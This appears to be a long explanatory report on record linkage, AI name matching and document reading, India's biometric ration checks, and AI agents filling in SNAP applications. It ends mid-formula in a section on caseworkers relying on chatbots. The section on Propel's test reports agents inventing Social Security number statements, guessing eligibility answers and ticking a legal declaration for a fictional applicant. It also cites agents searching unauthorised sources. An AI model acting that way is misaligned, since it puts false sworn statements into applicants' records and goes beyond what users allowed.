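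A name written in a non-Latin script may have several accepted spellings in Latin letters. *Structure-Guided Entity Resolution* (Chourasia, Kapoor and Patil, 2026) explains that in India, Subham and Shubham can be the same name. In its example, one man is Shubham Kumar Singh on his tax card, Shubham K Singh at his bank and ShubhamKumarSingh in a scanned utility bill. But Vipin and Bipin, which also differ by one letter, are different names.

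### How software matches two records

If every agency shared a reliable identity number, most name comparisons would be unnecessary. Without one, government bodies often match records using a statistical method that Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969. Britain's justice system uses it to link people's prison, probation and court records, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record*.

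The software starts by narrowing the search, because comparing every record with every other would take too long. For example, it might compare only people with the same birth year and the same first three letters of their forename. This filter would stop the software from comparing the records of someone who is Mohammed in one file and Muhammad in the other.

For each remaining pair, the software compares fields such as surname and date of birth. Two probabilities determine how much each field counts. Let m be the chance that the field agrees if both records belong to the same person, and u the chance that it agrees if they belong to different people. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Death registrations to Census linkage project* (2013) gives the weights, which in their basic form are

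agreement: log2(m/u)

disagreement: log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)).

Agreement normally adds to the score and disagreement subtracts from it. Each point doubles the odds that the records match. The score starts well below zero, because two records chosen at random probably belong to different people. A final score of M gives a match probability of 2^M/(1 + 2^M), and the software links pairs above a chosen threshold.

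The Ministry of Justice's *The Fellegi-Sunter model* gives an example in which a pair of records starts with a match weight of −6.67, or about a 1% chance of a match. The forename adds 4.74, the surname 6.49 and the email address 8.00, while differences in date of birth and city subtract 1.97 and 1.12. The total of about 9.5 corresponds to a 99.9% probability of a match.

### Why the same mismatch can mean different things

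Suppose a system uses m = 0.95 and u = 0.01 for surnames, so it assumes that 5% of true matches have surnames that differ. In a group whose names vary more between records, the true m might be 0.75. The correct weights for a mismatch are then

m = 0.95: log2(0.05/0.99) ≈ −4.3

m = 0.75: log2(0.25/0.99) ≈ −2.0.

People in this group have mismatched surnames five times as often as the system assumes, and each mismatch counts against them five times as heavily as it should. If the surnames in the ministry's example had differed, a weight of −4.3 would have lowered the match probability to 29%, while the correct weight would have left it at 67%. A threshold of 50% would therefore reject a pair of records that probably belongs to one person.

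Better weights can't help people whose records contain little other evidence that they match. If the ministry's pair also had no email addresses to compare, a surname mismatch would leave the probability of a match below 1% with either weight.

Agencies have to estimate m because they don't know which records belong together. The Australian statisticians estimated it from the files they were linking, or borrowed values from similar projects when that failed. A single value for everyone will mostly reflect the largest groups. Using 0.75 for everyone would be too lenient towards mismatches among people whose names rarely vary, and would join more strangers' records.

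The method also assumes that fields vary independently. But a recent immigrant may have a transliterated name, a new address and an estimated date of birth, all because of the same move. The software adds up the penalties as if each were separate evidence that the records belong to different people.

The Australian statisticians added a third weight for blank fields, log2(m_missing/u_missing), where m_missing is the chance that the field is blank in a true match and u_missing is the chance that it is blank in a false one. If these are equal, the weight is zero. A person with one name would then avoid the 4.3-point penalty for a mismatched surname, but would still lack the 6.6 points that other people get when their surnames agree.

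### Does adjusting for common names help?

Two records that share a very rare surname probably belong to the same person, while two that share the surname Smith may easily belong to different people. Many systems therefore give more weight to rare names. *Cluster-based name embeddings reduce ethnic disparities in record linkage quality* (Lam, Cortina-Borja and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this adjustment reduces ethnic disparities.

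Researchers took 848,566 records from North Carolina's voter register, introduced errors into 10% of forenames and 10% of surnames, and tried to link the altered records to the originals. They modelled the errors on real differences between the register's yearly editions. When every group had the same share of errors, the disparities between groups were fairly modest. In the harshest test, the researchers introduced errors into about 1% of White voters' names but over two-thirds of surnames among Indigenous and Pacific Islander voters.

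The table shows the share of true matches that three methods missed in the harshest test. The last method compares forenames by features such as length and the ratio of vowels to consonants, and adjusts for how common surnames are.

| Voters | Spelling only | Spelling with frequency adjustment | Name structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic White | 2.6% | 15.3% | 18.1% |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 15.8% | 23.9% | 18.7% |
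| Hispanic | 63.1% | 51.5% | 28.3% |
| Asian | 56.0% | 46.1% | 21.9% |
| Indigenous or Pacific Islander | 77.8% | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| All voters | 10.8% | 20.3% | 19.0% |

Frequency adjustment narrowed the gap in missed matches between Hispanic and White voters from 60.4 to 36.3 percentage points. (The abstract calls these false matches, but the full results show they are missed ones.) Slightly more than half of the narrowing came from missing more White voters rather than fewer Hispanic voters. The adjusted method also missed more Black voters than before, but because the gap for them narrowed too, an agency that tracked only the gaps would have counted this as progress.

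The adjusted method missed nearly twice as many people overall and made fewer false matches (0.55% compared with 1.8%), so part of the change comes from stricter matching. Comparing name structure helped Hispanic, Asian and Indigenous voters far more, but raised false matches to 4.3%.

Lam and colleagues chose the unequal error rates to stress-test the methods and did not measure how often each group's names contain errors. They found real discrepancies between consecutive years in only 0.17% of forenames and 0.67% of surnames. An agency that also compares addresses and full dates of birth should miss fewer people than these methods did. But the study compared only records whose forenames began with the same three letters, so it probably understates how often spelling-based methods fail.

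### Can language models recognise a name?

A language model may treat Shubham and Subham as variants of the same name but Vipin and Bipin as different names. Chourasia and colleagues tested this for Dream11, an Indian fantasy-sports platform that must verify its users' identities. They trained a small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to split Indian names into their parts and then judge whether two names belonged to the same person.

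The trained model was right on 99.02% of 50,000 real pairs. GPT-4o, which received instructions and examples but no special training, was right on 85.4%, and a standard measure of spelling similarity was right on 57.4%. The error rates imply that roughly four in five pairs were true matches, so answering yes every time would have scored about 80%. GPT-4o did only about five percentage points better than that, though it is an old model by late 2026.

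The trained model still rejected 1.1% of true matches. Names with several distortions, such as "SubhamKshr" and "KishoreShubham", remained difficult. Dream11 has stopped reviewing uncertain cases by hand and leaves customer service to help users the model wrongly rejects. That may be acceptable for a game, but a benefit office that did the same would make applicants responsible for getting its errors fixed.

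AI models can be much worse at matching names written outside the Latin alphabet. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026) asked five small, openly available models whether two names belonged to the same person. Each of the 601 matching pairs joined a person's usual name to an alias, birth name, nickname or pseudonym. The researchers asked the same question about the same people in each script.

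When prompted in Marathi, the model Qwen2.5-7B recognised 35.1% of the matching pairs in Latin letters but only 8.5% in Devanagari, the usual script for Marathi. It correctly rejected nearly all the pairs of different people in both scripts. In a separate test with 374 pairs in Malayalam, it recognised 48.8% in Latin letters and 5.3% in Malayalam script. Gemma-2-2b had the opposite bias, accepting 91.8% of the matching Devanagari pairs but also about three-quarters of the pairs of different people.

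Nobody can work out who a pseudonym belongs to from its spelling, so this test is harder than most of the name matching a benefit office needs. But Qwen still did worse in Devanagari among the 154 pairs with very similar spellings, recognising 10.8% of them, compared with 32.1% in Latin letters.

Much of Qwen's error came from too high a threshold for declaring a match. Its internal scores usually ranked true matches above false ones, and adding one constant to those scores raised its average accuracy across matching and non-matching pairs from 53% to 88%. The correction is simple, but an agency would need checked examples in each language to find the right constant, and it would probably have the fewest examples for the languages it encounters least.

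Other evidence suggests that software can match names across scripts without first converting them to Latin letters. *EnsembleLink*, a system described in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), combines language models with spelling comparisons. Removing the conversion step lowered its score by at most about three points on a 100-point measure of accuracy.

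### Reconciling names by hand

The US Railroad Retirement Board, which pays benefits to railway workers and their families, tells its staff to consider why two names differ. Its *Reconciliation of Names* (2014) allows staff to accept a difference caused by simplified or anglicised spelling, a standard nickname, the literal translation of a name into another language, or a popular or religious custom of reordering, adding or dropping names. A maiden name can explain a difference if it appears on both the evidence and the application, and an employer can confirm that work under another name was the claimant's.

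A spelling comparison would fail on some of these cases. If a man called Schneider became Taylor by translating his name, the two names would share almost no letters, but the board's staff could accept them.

If none of these explanations works, the claimant signs an affidavit that both names are theirs, and a responsible person signs another explaining how they know this. For a legal name change, staff need the original court document or a certified copy. These steps add to the compliance burden, and someone who has recently arrived or lost touch with relatives may have no suitable witness. But they give the claimant a way to resolve the mismatch.

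The rules don't come with data on how often staff apply them correctly, so they can't show that people outperform software. They could serve as instructions for a language model, but neither Chourasia and colleagues nor Gopal and colleagues tested a model with rules like these.

### How well can AI read the documents?

Software often has to read a name from a photo or scan before comparing it. The best models now read standard identity documents very accurately. *PolyOCR-Venus* (2026) reports scores of 98.55% for GPT-5.6-Sol on international passports and 99.53% for Qwen3.6 on identity cards. But a model with a 98.55% chance of reading each field correctly would make at least one mistake on about 14% of passports, assuming ten fields per passport and independent errors.

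Automated systems have more trouble identifying unfamiliar documents. Eberhardinger, Takenaka and Maucher (2026), in *Classification of Unseen Identity Documents for Document Forensics*, used a German police collection to test systems that identify a document's type and country from its appearance. The three better-performing model sizes got the type right 88–89% of the time for familiar documents, but only 25–27% of the time when the system had just one example of that type to work from. Results for these rare types ranged from about 9% to 50% between test samples.

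Which documents are rare depends on the collection. Iraqi and Syrian passports were the most common in this one, so a system built on it might recognise them more reliably than a passport from a small, wealthy country. The systems also used only the image, without reading its text, and a model that could read the country's name would probably do better.

Handwriting remains difficult even for strong models. In *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records*, Munim, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on about 130,000 pages from Bangladesh's land registers. On villages it had not seen in training, it scored 95% on index pages and 97% on full records. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 79% and 81%, even with worked examples. Specialised training can matter more than a model's general ability, but an office that receives a few foreign letters a year won't have that many labelled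 pages.

The trained model was least accurate on names. Its text for the owners' names, fathers' names and addresses was exactly right on only 31.3% of pages, although just 4.1% of the characters were wrong. Average accuracy across characters or fields can therefore look excellent even when most pages have a mistake in a name or address.

Munim and colleagues used the model's confidence to decide how carefully staff should check its work. Staff gave an index page a quick check if the model's confidence was at least 99% for every field. This applied to 53% of index pages, and 99.3% of those pages were entirely correct. Confidence almost never reached that level for the owners' details, so staff reviewed nearly all of those details in full. Operators still worked about three times as fast as when typing from scratch, without losing accuracy.

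This arrangement depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong. In five of the 15 test villages, fewer than 99% of the pages that passed were correct, so Munim and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold and an audit when the system moves to a new village.

### When a wrong name looks right

When a letter is blurred, a person may write down part of the word, while a language model may fill in something plausible. *WildHandBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models with people on 500 difficult handwritten documents, mostly in Chinese and English. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 71.85%, and people scored 77.09%. On plain text, the best model beat the people. But at least 63% of each model's wrong text was more predictable than what the writer had written, compared with 49% for people.

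A good typical score can also hide serious failures on damaged pages. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, tested models on 175 microfilmed pages from Uruguay's dictatorship. The best model misread 1.72% of characters on the median page, but its average was 11.17% because it failed badly on a few pages. Some models also silently corrected the original spelling. Gardella and colleagues warn that names and dates are especially vulnerable because the surrounding words give few clues to what they should be. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026) tested 18 models on deliberately degraded images and found that good results on clean pages don't reliably predict performance on damaged ones.

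These errors could make name-matching problems worse. If a model reads an unusual surname as a common one, the matching software may treat the result as evidence that the applicant is someone else. Staff who see only the extracted text would have no reason to suspect a mistake, since the wrong name looks normal. Showing them the scan beside the text, as the land-record system does, gives them a chance to notice the error.

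Reading documents more accurately doesn't help when the required document doesn't exist. The care worker's lease is legible, but it is in her aunt's name, so she needs the agency to accept another kind of proof.

### What a stricter identity check did in India

The best evidence on what happens when a government tightens identity checks comes from fingerprint scanners in Indian ration shops, not from language models. India's Public Distribution System sells heavily subsidised grain to poor households. Shopkeepers can profit by selling some of it on the open market instead, and one estimate put the diverted share at 42% nationwide in 2011–12.

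In August 2016, the state of Jharkhand began to give shops scanners connected to Aadhaar, India's national identity system. Each household had to link an Aadhaar number to its ration card, and a member had to scan a finger at every purchase. For *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2020) worked with the state to randomise which sub-districts got the scanners first. They compared 87 early sub-districts with 45 later ones, using government records and repeated surveys of 3,840 beneficiaries.

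The scanners alone did not reduce spending or the diversion of grain. They raised people's cost of collecting rations by 17%, partly because wasted trips doubled. The chance of receiving nothing in a given month rose by 2.4 percentage points, which implies that nearly 300,000 people lost access. This estimate is somewhat uncertain because it was significant only at the 10% level.

The harm fell mostly on the 23% of households that had not linked their cards when the study began. Their chance of receiving nothing rose by ten percentage points, an increase of about half. These households tended to be poorer and less educated. Someone whose finger failed to scan three times could ask for a code by text message, but shops had no effective way to override the system for a household with an unlinked card.

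In July 2017, the state began using the scanners' records to decide how much grain to send each shop, a policy called reconciliation. If the records showed that a shop should still have grain in stock, the state sent less. It counted everything left over since the scanners arrived, up to 11 months' worth, although many shopkeepers no longer had the grain.

The value of goods the state sent out fell by 37% in the early areas and 19% in the later ones. Most of the drop came from reduced diversion, but households bore 34% of it in the early areas and 22% in the later ones. In the first month, 1.7 million more people received nothing. The policy was so unpopular that the state paused it after four months.

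Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point, and the published version gives the same total (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025). About 0.3 million lost access because of the identity check and 1.2 to 1.7 million because of reconciliation. More of the harm therefore came from how the state used the new records, including its decision to hold shops responsible for old stock. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that the state could have reduced diversion without hurting households on average if it had not held shops responsible for that stock.

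### The dispute over the Indian results

The economists Jean Drèze, Reetika Khera and Anmol Somanchi had already studied the scanners and concluded that they caused "pain without gain". In September 2020, they argued on the policy website Ideas for India that Muralidharan and colleagues' public summaries gave the misleading impression that a randomised experiment had shown a fall in corruption. The experiment had found no such fall. Corruption fell later, during reconciliation, which began everywhere at once.

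They also doubted that the reduction meant much. In their view, the state had briefly recovered past losses from shopkeepers and households before the policy collapsed. Over the four months, households bore 49% of the cut in grain. False identity was not the main problem either, since at most 3% of beneficiaries were fake. A fingerprint check can't stop a shopkeeper from handing over less grain than the customer signs for.

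One example is a widow whose worn fingerprints won't scan. Before reconciliation, a shopkeeper could give her rice anyway, because it cost him nothing. Afterwards, the state would count that rice as still in his shop and send him less, so helping her would cost him money. The new records limited his ability to make exceptions as well as his ability to steal.

Muralidharan and colleagues replied in October with *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, published by Ideas for India. They agreed that the scanners alone had brought no improvement, and accepted that they should have made clear which results came from the experiment. But they defended the finding that reconciliation reduced diversion. Supplies of sugar, salt and kerosene, which the state did not reconcile, showed no similar drop. The effects were also larger in areas with more old stock, as one would expect if reconciliation caused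 them.

In November, Drèze, Khera and Somanchi (2020) replied in *Balancing corruption and exclusion* that their main concern was whether any reduction would last. The comparison with sugar, salt and kerosene is strong evidence that diversion fell in July 2017, but four months of a failing policy can't show what a stable one would achieve. The clean-slate estimate is also a prediction about a policy that Jharkhand never tried during the study.

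Muralidharan and colleagues point to their earlier research in Andhra Pradesh, where biometric payments reduced diversion and improved people's experience of the service. Andhra Pradesh introduced its system over several years and let staff override failed checks, whereas Jharkhand rolled out its scanners within months, mainly to save money. Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that a government's priorities and procedures matter more than the technology. Drèze and colleagues reply that someone advising beneficiaries should still warn them against further uses of the system, because Jharkhand's government was unlikely to become more sensitive to beneficiaries' needs.

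## What happens when an agent fills in a form for a household it did not expect?

Jharkhand's scanners did the most harm to households with incomplete records. An agent acting for an applicant can itself add wrong information to a record before any official sees the case. When a form requires information the user hasn't given, the agent can ask for it, leave the field blank or guess.

### Two agents and a very simple household

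Propel's *Can AI Agents Help People Apply for SNAP?* describes a 2026 test of two consumer products, ChatGPT Agent and Claude Cowork, on the online SNAP applications in California and Florida. Propel's staff made up an applicant, Jane Smith, who was single, out of work, living alone and born in 2000. She had no income and $5,000 in a checking account, and she paid her $1,000 monthly rent from savings. The staff gave the agents these facts and her contact details, and told them to fill in the form without submitting it.

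Both agents found the right website and programme, although the instructions said "food stamps", a phrase neither website uses. They carried on past the minimum application and worked out a missing ZIP code. ChatGPT stopped to check the flat number. Claude couldn't upload a bank statement, but it noticed that the balance on it didn't match the one in the application. Neither agent completed the whole form within an hour without help.

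The phone number in the instructions had an extra digit. Both agents entered the first ten digits, even though Claude had spotted the mistake. When the agents lacked an answer, they usually guessed. Propel considers some of these guesses statistically reasonable, but it objects to agents guessing anything that affects whether someone qualifies or how much they get.

The agents also invented statements about Jane's Social Security number, which the instructions didn't include. ChatGPT wrote that she didn't have one and would provide it later. Claude wrote that she had applied for one but hadn't received it. Propel thinks the agents had conflicting instructions to finish the job and to avoid sensitive data. Under eCFR's *Part 273—Certification of Eligible Households*, anyone who fails to provide a number loses their own SNAP benefits. If Jane had signed the form, she would also have sworn that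 the invented statement was true.

Both agents ticked a box confirming that she had read the Statement of Understanding, a legal declaration. They also chose paperless notices for her, which could cause someone who rarely checks email to miss a deadline.

Propel calls this an exploratory test, not a reproducible evaluation. It involved no real applicants and produced no error rates. Jane's case was also about as easy as a SNAP application gets. She lived alone, so the agents never had to work out who belonged to her household. Newer models may do better, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test. Propel wants agencies to label applications that an agent helped prepare and to track how many they refuse for administrative reasons, which would show how often such problems occur in practice.

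### Why a guess fails the same people every time

An agent that fills gaps with the most likely value will do well on average. Suppose that 97% of adults who apply with a child are the child's parents. An agent that always enters "parent" is wrong for every grandparent, aunt and older sibling in the other 3%. A typist who gets 3% of entries wrong at random is just as accurate, but those mistakes could affect any applicant, and a second attempt would usually fix them. A grandmother who starts again with the same agent will probably get the same wrong answer.

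Asking would prevent this, but an agent that asks about everything saves nobody much work. Let p be the agent's confidence in its best guess, L the loss if the guess is wrong, and c the cost of a question in time and bother. Guessing costs (1 − p)L on average, while asking costs c if the person answers correctly. The agent should therefore ask when

(1 − p)L > c.

Suppose the agent is 97% confident in its guess (p = 0.97), a mistake costs $300 (L) and asking costs $1 (c). Guessing then costs $9 on average. The agent should guess only if p is above 1 − c/L, or about 99.7%. For a minor preference, where a mistake costs $5, the threshold is 80%.

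This only works if the agent's confidence matches its accuracy. If it is 99.9% confident in answers that are right 97% of the time, it will estimate the cost of guessing at 30 cents and won't ask. The confidence also has to apply to the specific applicant. Once the care worker mentions that she lives in her aunt's flat, the share of all applicants who live only with their own children is no longer a good guide to her household.

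People can also answer wrongly. If the person's answer is right with probability q, asking is worthwhile only when

(q − p)L > c.

People who are asked how many people are in their household may count everyone at the address. In that case q could be lower than p, and asking would do more harm than good. Asking the care worker whether she usually buys and cooks food separately from her aunt should produce a much more reliable answer, because she can answer without knowing SNAP's definition of a household.

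SNAP applicants can also leave some questions blank, because the eligibility worker can ask about them at the interview. If the user isn't available to answer, leaving a question blank is usually better than inventing an answer, provided the website allows it.

### How small errors add up

A form can go wrong in many places. If an agent fills in 15 fields and gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of a completely correct form is

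0.98^15 ≈ 0.74.

About one form in four will therefore contain a mistake. At 90% accuracy per field, 21% of forms would be entirely correct. To get 95% of forms entirely correct, the agent would need about 99.7% accuracy per field.

In practice, errors are likely to be concentrated in some people's forms. Suppose accuracy per field is 99% for nine-tenths of applicants and 89% for the tenth with unusual circumstances. Average accuracy per field is still 98%, and 79% of all forms are completely correct, slightly more than before. But 86% of ordinary applicants get a correct form, compared with 17% of those with unusual circumstances.

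One wrong guess can also cause others. If an agent includes the aunt in the care worker's household, it will look for the aunt's wages and savings, and may enter them too. Some mistakes, such as a wrong notification setting, are easy to change, but a wrong household can lead to a refusal.

### Shared custody

Federal rules don't specify which SNAP household a child belongs to when the child alternates between two parents' homes, so states set their own.

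The Missouri Department of Social Services places the child in the household that provides most of their meals. If the meals are split equally, the parents choose, and if they can't agree, the child goes with whichever household applies first. The Kansas Department for Children and Families follows much the same order. West Virginia doesn't use meals or the percentage of custody to decide. If a child is already on one parent's case there, the parents have to agree before the state will move the child to the other parent's case.

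The West Virginia Office of Inspector General's *Decision of State Hearing Officer* (2025) concerns a father who asked the state to add his two sons to the SNAP case he shared with his fiancée. A family court had named him the primary residential parent in April 2025, and he testified that the boys' mother had not seen them since June. The state refused because the boys had been on their mother's case for several years. The hearing officer upheld the refusal because there was no evidence that the mother had agreed to the change.

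An agent that entered "two sons, living with me" would have described this family as the father did, and the request would still have failed. In West Virginia, the agent should ask whether anyone else already receives SNAP for the children, and in Missouri, it should ask who provides most of their meals. If the meals are equal and the parents disagree, a Missouri parent could lose the claim by delaying, so an agent might do better to file the minimum application immediately and ask questions afterwards.

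### Relatives raising children

A grandmother raising two grandchildren can't claim SNAP for the children alone, though she might reasonably expect to. MassLegalHelp's *Who cannot be a separate SNAP household?* explains that she and her income must be included in the case with them. SNAP's parental-control rule covers any child under 18 who depends on her, financially or otherwise, unless state law treats the child as an adult.

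But if a government foster care programme placed the children with her, she can choose whether to include them. These two families could look identical on a form that asks only for names, ages and relationships, so the agent needs to ask how the children came to live there.

If an agent lists the grandmother as the children's mother, that statement is false, but it might not change the household size or the benefit. If the agent doesn't ask about foster care, every entry could be accurate, but the grandmother might not learn about a choice that affects how much she receives. An agent that checks only whether each field is accurate would miss the second problem.

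### Housemates

According to MassLegalHelp's summary, unrelated housemates count as separate households if they buy and prepare most of their food separately, so four friends who share dinner on Sundays can still be separate households. But two housemates who have a child together count as one household even if they aren't married.

A person who pays a housemate a reasonable amount for meals is a boarder and can't apply for SNAP separately from the household that feeds them. Someone who pays less counts as a member of that household. A reasonable amount is at least the maximum SNAP benefit for a household of the boarder's size if they get more than two meals a day, and at least two-thirds of that benefit if they get two or fewer.

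An agent that treats every housemate as a household of one may usually be right, but it will be wrong about a student whose landlady cooks for him. He is unlikely to mention the arrangement unless the agent asks who pays for the food.

### Families with different immigration statuses

The tax-and-spending law of July 2025 ended SNAP eligibility for refugees, people granted asylum and parolees (people allowed into the country temporarily), according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USDA issues memo on the implementation of SNAP eligibility*. *SNAP Noncitizen Eligibility Frequently Asked Questions*, from North Carolina's health department, lists who qualifies there from 1 February 2026, including citizens, some Pacific islanders, Cuban and Haitian entrants, and permanent residents who have waited five years or are exempt from the wait.

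Suppose a refugee who is not yet a permanent resident wants to apply for SNAP with her son, who was born in the United States. An agent that learned the old rule might treat both as eligible. An agent that applies the new rule to the whole family might wrongly discourage her from applying, even though her son is a citizen. NCDHHS's *SNAP Noncitizen Eligibility* states that eligible family members continue to receive benefits and that only the people applying need to provide immigration documents.

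An agent therefore needs to ask who is applying before it asks about anyone's status. If a parent who isn't applying has no Social Security number, leaving it out doesn't disqualify the child. Writing that the parent has applied for a number, as Claude did for Jane, would put a false statement about an immigrant into a government record.

A false statement can cost an immigrant far more than $300. If the loss would be $10,000, the agent should ask unless it is at least 99.99% sure of the answer. Some families also worry about the public charge rule, which governs whether immigration officials can count a person's use of benefits against them. According to FRAC's *What Anti-Hunger Advocates Should Know About the New Public Charge Rule* (2026), a new version took effect on 18 September.

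However, an agent can't establish what the law is by asking the user. Under USDA's October 2025 memo, refugees who become permanent residents would generally have to wait five years. By 9 December, the department had issued revised answers for states in *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Provisions of the One Big Beautiful Bill* (2025). Law360's *Judge Nixes USDA's SNAP Deadline, Immigrant Benefit Rules* reports that an Oregon federal judge has also ruled the department's guidance barring certain noncitizens unlawful, in a case brought by 21 states and the District of Columbia. An agent that relies on the October memo could be wrong even if the family answers every question correctly. It would need to check the current rule in the family's state or send them to a legal aid office.

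### Do models ask the right questions?

No published study appears to have measured how often agents assume citizenship or a conventional family when they have not been given that information. The benefit questions Kearney and colleagues used included all the details a model needed, so it did not have to assume anything.

Toles, Balwani and colleagues (2025), in *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making*, use a test called BeNYfits, which covers 82 benefits and services in New York City, from tax credits to housing. The model receives the eligibility rules for several of them and talks to a simulated user whose household has up to six members. It asks one question at a time, and after each answer it decides whether it has enough information to predict what the household qualifies for. The researchers score both its accuracy and the number of questions, since a long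 conversation is itself a burden.

The main score combines precision and recall, as in the gov.uk test, but applies them to predictions that a household qualifies. Random guessing scored 36.3 out of 100, and GPT-4o, instructed to reason before each step, scored 35.7. The best ordinary method scored 42.2 and took about 24 turns.

Toles and colleagues also built ProADA, a system that asks users for missing facts. GPT-4o first translates each benefit's rules into a short computer program, which the system runs on an empty record of the user. When the program needs a fact that isn't in the record, it stops and the language model asks the user for it. The program then runs again, and the process repeats until it reaches a decision. ProADA scored 55.6 and took about 17 turns.

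The average hides a large difference between two groups of households. One group of 25 followed real population statistics as closely as possible. The other group of 56 covered as many different routes through the rules as the researchers could find among 10,000 random households, so it contained many more unusual combinations. ProADA scored 60.8 on the first group and 50.4 on the second. Given how many households qualified, guessing would score about 24 and 49. (The paper's results table has these two chance scores the wrong way round.)

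ProADA found only 39% of the benefits that the more varied households qualified for, compared with 67% for the realistic ones. When it predicted that a varied household qualified, it was right 71% of the time. Most of its mistakes with these households would have discouraged someone from claiming a benefit they could get. One of the researchers took the agent's place for 39 decisions from the varied group and got 89.7% right, so the necessary information was available to anyone who asked for it.

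The mistakes resemble the ones in the family cases above. Models asked how old a child was without checking that the household had any children. They often asked only about the user, even though another household member might qualify, and sometimes confused one member with another. They also missed uncommon arrangements, such as parents who live with their children but don't claim them as tax dependents. ProADA in particular couldn't continue sensibly when someone answered "I don't know", which a person with a complicated family is likely to say.

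GPT-4o and the two Llama 3.1 models in the study are old by late 2026, so these scores probably understate what current agents can do. The simulated households also had artificial combinations of traits, because the researchers mostly drew each trait separately.

### Have newer agents learned to ask?

Better models still ask few useful questions. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gave nine recent models 74 web tasks, such as ordering food or booking a stay. A language model rewrote each request in the words of different invented people, including retired people and a recent immigrant. The models met 68.9% of the requirements with the original instructions, but only 44.1% with the rewritten requests.

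Across 3,330 runs, the models asked 609 questions, fewer than one for every five runs. Only 24% of these were about something the user had left out. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question didn't raise its completion rate on the rewritten requests, which went from 43.4% to 42.1%.

In 59.9% of the cases where the rewritten request did worse, the model had acted on what the user said and still got something wrong. Only 17.1% lost points solely because the user had never mentioned a requirement. That share was 22.9% for older users and 6.2% for experts, so asking for missing details matters more for people who don't know what to mention. The users were simulated and none of the tasks was a benefit application, so the exact figures may not apply to real applicants.

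The right answers can still help. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarifying goals the instructions left vague or incomplete raises agents' success rate by about 15 percentage points. Without an answer from the user, an agent may look for one where it shouldn't. Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GapLeak*, found that web agents often searched sources the user hadn't authorised and sometimes disclosed information about family members.

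Developers can train agents to better judge when to ask the user a question. *CLEAT* (2026), a training method for this purpose, produced an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether a question was needed about 84% of the time. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained Microsoft's web agent to ask for missing required fields and to get permission before submitting a form. They discarded training examples in which the agent made up information about the user.

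This training addresses the kind of mistake both agents made with Jane's Social Security number, but it might not help the care worker. If a form asks only who lives at her address, she can complete every required field without mentioning the kitchen. An agent would have to compare her answers with SNAP's rules to notice that something was missing.

A caseworker may notice the agent's mistake. Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery* (2026) describes a form-filling assistant that about a dozen staff in Riverside County used while meeting families. It searches the organisation's databases, lists missing information before it starts, and attaches an explanation to each field it fills in. The caseworker then corrects and approves the application. Nava (2026), one of the assistant's developers, completed the pilot with real families and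 scheduled a presentation of the results for 27 August. Neither the article nor Nava's announcement reports how often the assistant's entries were wrong, or how many mistakes caseworkers caught.

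## Do human review and appeal catch the errors?

Riverside County's caseworkers could correct the assistant's entries before they approved an application. Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia similarly say that people still make the decisions when their states use error-checking software. This protects applicants only if those people notice the software's mistakes or someone harmed by a mistake can get it corrected afterwards.

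### How well caseworkers judge a chatbot's advice

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment with 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. The caseworkers had four years of experience on average, and they help clients apply for benefits but don't decide who gets them. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules and was asked not to look anything up. The questions covered mistakes that agencies often make, and caseworkers said only about half the questions resembled their daily work.

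A control group of 31 saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion for each question. The researchers had collected correct and incorrect suggestions from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini beforehand, so they could set the accuracy of each person's chatbot at one of ten levels, from 53% to 100%.

Without a chatbot, caseworkers got 49% of the questions right, compared with the 20–25% expected from guessing. Chatbots with 53–73% accuracy raised this by 8 percentage points, those with 80–93% accuracy by 24 points, and those with 96–100% accuracy by 27 points. Caseworkers began to score lower than their chatbots when chatbot accuracy reached about 80%, and the gap was large above 90%. With the best chatbots, caseworkers averaged 76%, although they could have scored nearly 100% by copying every suggestion.

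To separate the effects of good and bad advice, the researchers looked at 35 questions for which they had a plausible wrong suggestion. The table shows how often caseworkers chose the right answer.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |

On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut the share of right answers from 75% to about 30%. Many caseworkers therefore followed bad advice on questions they could have answered themselves. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the exact figure is uncertain. On hard questions, caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion answered correctly 13% of the time. That is worse than guessing, probably because the researchers had picked the most convincing wrong suggestions they could find.

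Caseworkers also ignored good advice. Those whose chatbot was always right answered 65% of hard questions correctly, nearly three times the control group's score, but they still rejected a correct answer about a third of the time.

Both failures probably happened because caseworkers couldn't tell good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between how accurate they thought their chatbot was and how accurate it actually was was 0.04, practically zero. They reported following about 70% of suggestions, and their rate of agreement didn't change significantly with the chatbot's quality.

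### Why rare cases are the hardest to review

A reviewer who has seldom met a situation is probably in much the same position as these caseworkers were on hard questions. Their own knowledge is little better than a guess, so even mediocre advice can help. If a chatbot is right on a share a of some kind of question, caseworkers using it will on average answer

ra + w(1 − a)

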